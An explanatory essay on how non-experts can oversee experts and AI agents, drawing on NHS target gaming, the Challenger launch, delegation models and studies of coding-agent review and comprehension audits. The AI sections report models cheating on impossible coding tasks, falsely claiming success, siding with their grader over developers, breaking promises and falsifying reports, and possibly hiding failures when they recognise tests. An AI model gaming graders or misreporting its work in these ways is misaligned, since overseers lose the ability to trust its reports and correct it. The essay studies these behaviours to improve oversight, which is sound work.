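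The best reply is that developers do get feedback if they move in small steps, which is largely how airliners became safe. Current models misbehave often and fairly openly. The paper reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Failures like these did little harm and gave developers something to study. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, safety methods that worked on one will probably work on the next, and when they start to fail, the first failures will probably be small. Developers can also release a model to a few users first and limit what it can do.

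This reply is convincing for problems that grow gradually and visibly. It is weaker for a model that gets better at recognising tests, because developers see fewer failures whether the model has really improved or is just hiding them better. Developers must also judge which steps are small, and the 737 MAX shows how that can go wrong. Even if each safety assessment has only a 1% chance of being disastrously wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one such error over 20 generations, assuming the errors are independent.

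The paper accepts that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but doubts that methods tested on them will carry over to models more capable than people. It suggests having non-specialists test ways of supervising a model on questions that only specialists can answer, or on finished research too recent to be in the model's training data. The known answers would show how often each method fails. This would allow safe trial and error, but only on problems that someone has already solved.

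### Targets in English hospitals

A record can also look good because the people who produce it have learned what is measured. In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for health organisations in England, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor ratings risked being publicly shamed and losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with other evidence in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

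| Target | Reported result | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients wait no more than four hours | The share waiting longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004–05, the official figures had 96% of patients meeting the target, but only 77% did in a patient survey |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes |
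| Nobody waits more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of the 41 organisations they checked |
| New eye patients get a prompt appointment | One large hospital met the target | It had cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years |

Some managers met the targets without falsifying anything. They kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital could see them within four hours, or moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. Someone who read only the official waiting times would not have seen any of this.

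Even so, the improvement was probably at least partly real. In March 2003, England reported almost no waits of more than a year, but 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited that long. None of those three used star ratings. Auditors also found that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, later argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

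The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organisations they examined. Nobody checked the figures systematically, so the true extent of gaming is unknown. Ministers who wanted to announce shorter waiting times had little reason to look for gaming. The star ratings also missed much of what matters in a hospital. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

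Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data, keeping some details of the assessment unpredictable and making random visits. An overseer can do much of this without medical training. Phoning 50 recent patients to ask how long they waited can reveal that the official figures are wrong, although patients' memories are not exact either. Finding out that a hospital has neglected its eye patients is harder, because the overseer must think to ask about appointments that no target covers.

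### A model that sides with its grader

Training puts AI models under similar pressure, and they are scored far more often than any hospital. Anthropic's research agents have already raised their scores by cheating. It is harder to tell whether a well-behaved model is trying to do what its developers want or only what earns a high score. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the automated grader rewards what the developers want.

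To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and articles. In one set, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In another set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. If each copy used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

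The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. If a model learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks, it might use them because it assumed that users liked them too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the task itself, because a model that saw them there might recognise a test and choose the answer that would look best.

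They first tried the method on three models they had trained, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less.

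Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

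An overseer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The left-hand column shows that the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The later version broke its promise about as often before it learned from any of the documents as it did in the left-hand column. A second test, in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

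Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run of this kind, mostly with short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. But they also examined two models that another group had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one task, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

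Apollo Research reports in *Scheming research* that visible misbehaviour is declining in the most advanced models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they think their graders reward. More good results of the same kind can't answer that question. A model that tries to please its grader could be useful for work that someone can check well, since honest work would earn the best marks. The accountant could reasonably use it to calculate late fees, which can be checked against the invoices. But correct late fees would be poor evidence that the model would also report a data leak that its grader could not detect.

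## Approving, refusing and stopping

The accountant who cannot detect a data leak can still refuse to install the late-fee program, or can switch it off later. Neither requires knowing how to program. Lawmakers rely heavily on this power. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to intervene and override them.

Knowing when to use the power is harder. A switch that is never used gives the accountant no control, but switching the program off whenever something looked odd would soon leave the accountant working out fees by hand again. Stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. When the late-fee program lost its connection after 25 fees, the half-finished run led to customers paying twice. Before relying on a stop button, the accountant should ask what the program leaves behind when it stops, and test the button on a copy of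 the accounts.

### Who really decides

Shareholders have the right to vote on a merger, but they may know too little to do more than approve what the directors propose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model shows how an overseer can keep formal authority while losing real authority.

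An overseer and an expert have to choose one of several projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. The overseer learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the expert does so with probability *e*. An overseer who learns this picks the project that is best for the overseer. Otherwise the overseer approves whatever the expert proposes, and on average gets a share *α* of the best outcome. In the simplest version only two projects are worth doing, and *α* is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. If neither party learns anything, they do nothing. As a share of the best outcome, the overseer can expect

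*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*

Suppose the overseer has a 10% chance of learning the facts and the expert has a 90% chance. If *α* is 0.5, the overseer can expect 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.51. If *α* is 0.9, the figure rises to 0.83. To get the same improvement without changing the expert's aims, the overseer would have to raise their own chance of learning the facts from 10% to about 69%.

In 81% of cases in this example, the overseer approves a proposal without understanding it. The right to refuse matters only when both parties know the facts and want different things. That happens with probability *E* × *e* × (1 − *α*), or 4.5% of the time when *α* is 0.5. If the overseer gave up that right and both parties still investigated as hard as before, the overseer's expected share would fall only from 0.51 to 0.46.

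### When approval is a bad bet

The formula depends on generous assumptions: each party learns everything or nothing, an expert who has learned nothing admits it, and, most importantly, the expert's favourite project does the overseer some good on average, so *α* is above zero. The formula also leaves out the time and effort the overseer spends on learning, which Aghion and Tirole subtract.

In the basic model, it matters little whether the overseer can verify what the expert reports, because approval is still a good bet as long as *α* is positive. But some projects may leave the overseer worse off than doing nothing. If the expert's evidence can't be faked, the overseer can refuse to approve anything until the expert proves that the proposal isn't one of the harmful ones. An expert who can fake the proof can defeat this safeguard, and *α* may then be negative, which the original model rules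 out. The table keeps the same chances of learning the facts, 10% and 90%.

| *α* | Overseer approves what they can't judge | Overseer refuses what they can't judge | Expert decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 | 0.10 | −0.44 |

An ignorant overseer therefore has to know whether the expert's proposals tend to help or harm, which is a question about the expert more than about the work. Even a small chance of disaster can be enough reason to refuse. Suppose there is a 95% chance that *α* is 0.9, and a 5% chance that the expert will propose something that causes a loss 20 times as large as the best project's gain. The average payoff from approving is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 20, or about −0.15, so the overseer should refuse even though the expert is 95% likely to be helpful.

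An overseer of AI can't assume that *α* is the same for every task. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval may share the overseer's goals only on work the grader can score.

### Stopping work that has already begun

Many overseers let the expert start without permission but keep the right to stop the work later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Stopping causes a loss, so the overseer stops the work only when an alternative is better by more than that loss. If abandoning a half-built billing system costs €2,000, its owner will put up with a design that is €500 worse than another, but not one that is €10,000 worse. The loss usually grows as the work goes on, so an overseer who is slow to understand a project may find a fault only when stopping would do more harm than the fault.

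Overseers who are rushed or overloaded also approve proposals without properly checking them, so their authority becomes merely formal. In the model, an overseer spends less time investigating a product that will soon be obsolete before approving it. A manager with many subordinates can give each one less attention. Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload is good for a firm, because subordinates look harder for good projects when they expect to get their way. It isn't obvious that an AI agent would work harder for that reason, so someone who supervises twenty agents may lose control as an overloaded manager does, without gaining the extra initiative.

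### Waiting for someone to complain

An overseer who can't tell when to stop the work may learn it from the people it affects. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrasted two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, members of Congress inspect an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for citizens, companies or campaign groups to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress may still control agencies it seldom inspects, because an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave.

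According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), Congress has tended to prefer alarms to patrols, partly because patrols take time and win few votes. Alarms also suit an overseer without expertise, since the person who complains has often already found the problem.

But the person who complains may be wrong or lying. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that the power to reject an agency's proposals is useless to legislators who can't tell good proposals from bad ones, so that delegating a decision is the same as abdicating it. Legislators can investigate for themselves, which uses up the time they hoped to save by delegating, or they can ask the agency or an outsider, either of whom may have a motive to mislead them.

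In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on their article, Bawn (1994) gives three reasons to believe an informant: the informant gave something up to make the report, would suffer for lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. The accountant can use all of these without knowing any programming. A customer who takes a morning off work to bring in bank statements, for example, probably did pay twice. Bawn adds that groups who raise alarms usually hold more extreme views than Congress or the agency. This does less harm than it might because legislators generally know what the coal industry or an environmental group wants and can allow for it.

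Silence is harder to interpret. Customers who pay a late fee twice will telephone, but customers whom the program forgets to charge will not. An accountant who fixed only reported faults would therefore gradually make the program too lenient. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, study this problem in government, where lopsided information from outside leads to lopsided political control. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that decisions also become biased and inconsistent when the signals are crude and the subject is complicated. The leaked customer list may produce no signal at all, because the people on it don't know that anyone has read it.

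### The night before the Challenger launch

People who have the power to stop can also receive a warning and go ahead anyway. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

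The design allowed for no damage to the rings. Engineers first found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They looked for the cause and classed the damage as an acceptable risk, because they calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety and there was a second ring behind the first. When later flights brought more damage, they did the same, and came to expect results that had once been warnings. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, people accepted more risk step by step by following their organisation's procedures for judging it, and nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

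Boeing's staff kept their worst doubts about the 737 MAX inside the company, but the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets told NASA. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected that the evidence linking cold to leaks was weak, because the rings that sealed the rockets' joints had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

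The engineers had compared only flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged the rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer launches. An overseer can ask what happened on the other flights without knowing anything about rubber, though the question is much easier to think of afterwards.

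A stopping rule fixed in advance does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time of the decision, but it can still be waived. In 1985 NASA made the damaged rings a formal constraint on launching, and a manager then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers now approve and refuse AI agents' work every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, held in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

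Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. When an agent went wrong partway through, correcting it often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the remaining effort went into reviewing finished code. One developer read and approved every line of any code that would join a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. Approving code took no further work that day, but developers who refused it and asked for a correction felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts as well.

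The developers took shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right, although silent defects pass tests by definition. They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd. When the subject was new to them, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

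The FAA relied on Boeing in much the same way, delegating the most in the areas it understood least. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that trusting an agent with unfamiliar work can still be sensible if the agent is usually helpful and its mistakes do little harm. That trust would be reasonable for a prototype but reckless for a payment system. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let mistakes through, because the researchers relied on developers' accounts of their work and did not observe it. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to leave the agents unsupervised.

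### Approving until nobody is checking

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and that the approvals they give when tired could make the agents worse. If developers train a model on approvals, and people approve whatever is easy to skim, the model learns to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which lead people to check even less.

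The paper presents this loop as a possibility and has no measurements of it. Its separate claim that overseers lose skill has more support, though some of the evidence comes from self-reports and from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for someone to read, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan, and that agents change faster than people can get used to them.

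Approval records alone can't show whether the loop has begun. Suppose a developer refused 10% of an agent's requests in January and 2% in June. The agent may have improved, or the developer may have stopped reading the requests. The paper suggests watching whether review times fall while approvals hold steady, and planting known errors in the agent's work. If the developer refused 18 of 20 planted errors in January and nine of 20 in June, the more likely explanation is tiredness or lost skill.

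Other remedies try to keep the overseer thinking. The overseer can write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of approving one. The agent can present related actions together, so that it asks for permission less often. Employers can have people do some of the work without AI and rotate them between tasks. They can also make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. Some of this will be unpopular, since there are early signs that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

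### Stopping when nobody understands the work

AI companies face this problem in their own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, since routine code may need little comment. The decline in comments was also nearly as large for code with no detectable AI involvement.

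The proposal, published in October 2026, is to examine the people instead of the code. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral exam for a doctorate. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

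For every important question, at least one person must have an adequate answer. The auditor expects the team to thoroughly understand the design, the software's behavior and the reasons for the team's choices, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain the model's own behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands that work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything.

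In one invented example, a team has built software that picks the best of several trained models. The team explains the design well and says the software ignores any training run that ends early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, they find that it gives unfinished runs the median score of the completed ones, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. In a second example, an engineer handled an odd result badly but can explain what was done and admits the weakness when questioned. That team passes, because the audit measures understanding and not whether the work is correct.

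A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff about 150 hours. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access.

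The audit would let a company's board or a regulator stop work it could not judge itself, because it would only need to read the grade. But the auditors would have to know the field about as well as the staff they question, and few people with that knowledge work outside the companies. An auditor who depends on a company for income or access also has a reason to be lenient. Staff could cram before the meeting, although the short notice makes that harder.

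A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. Challenger's engineers could have explained their joint in detail and given their reasons for accepting the damage, so they might well have met the standard. If AI systems come to do research that no person can follow, the companies would have to give up the research or lower the standard, and competition would push them to lower it.

The pause itself may be the weakest part of the proposal. Auditors would monitor whether a company complies, but the company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce the pause, and they have the most to lose from a delay. They could grant themselves exceptions, as NASA's manager did with the launch constraint. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be an outside mandate that holds competing companies to the same standard.
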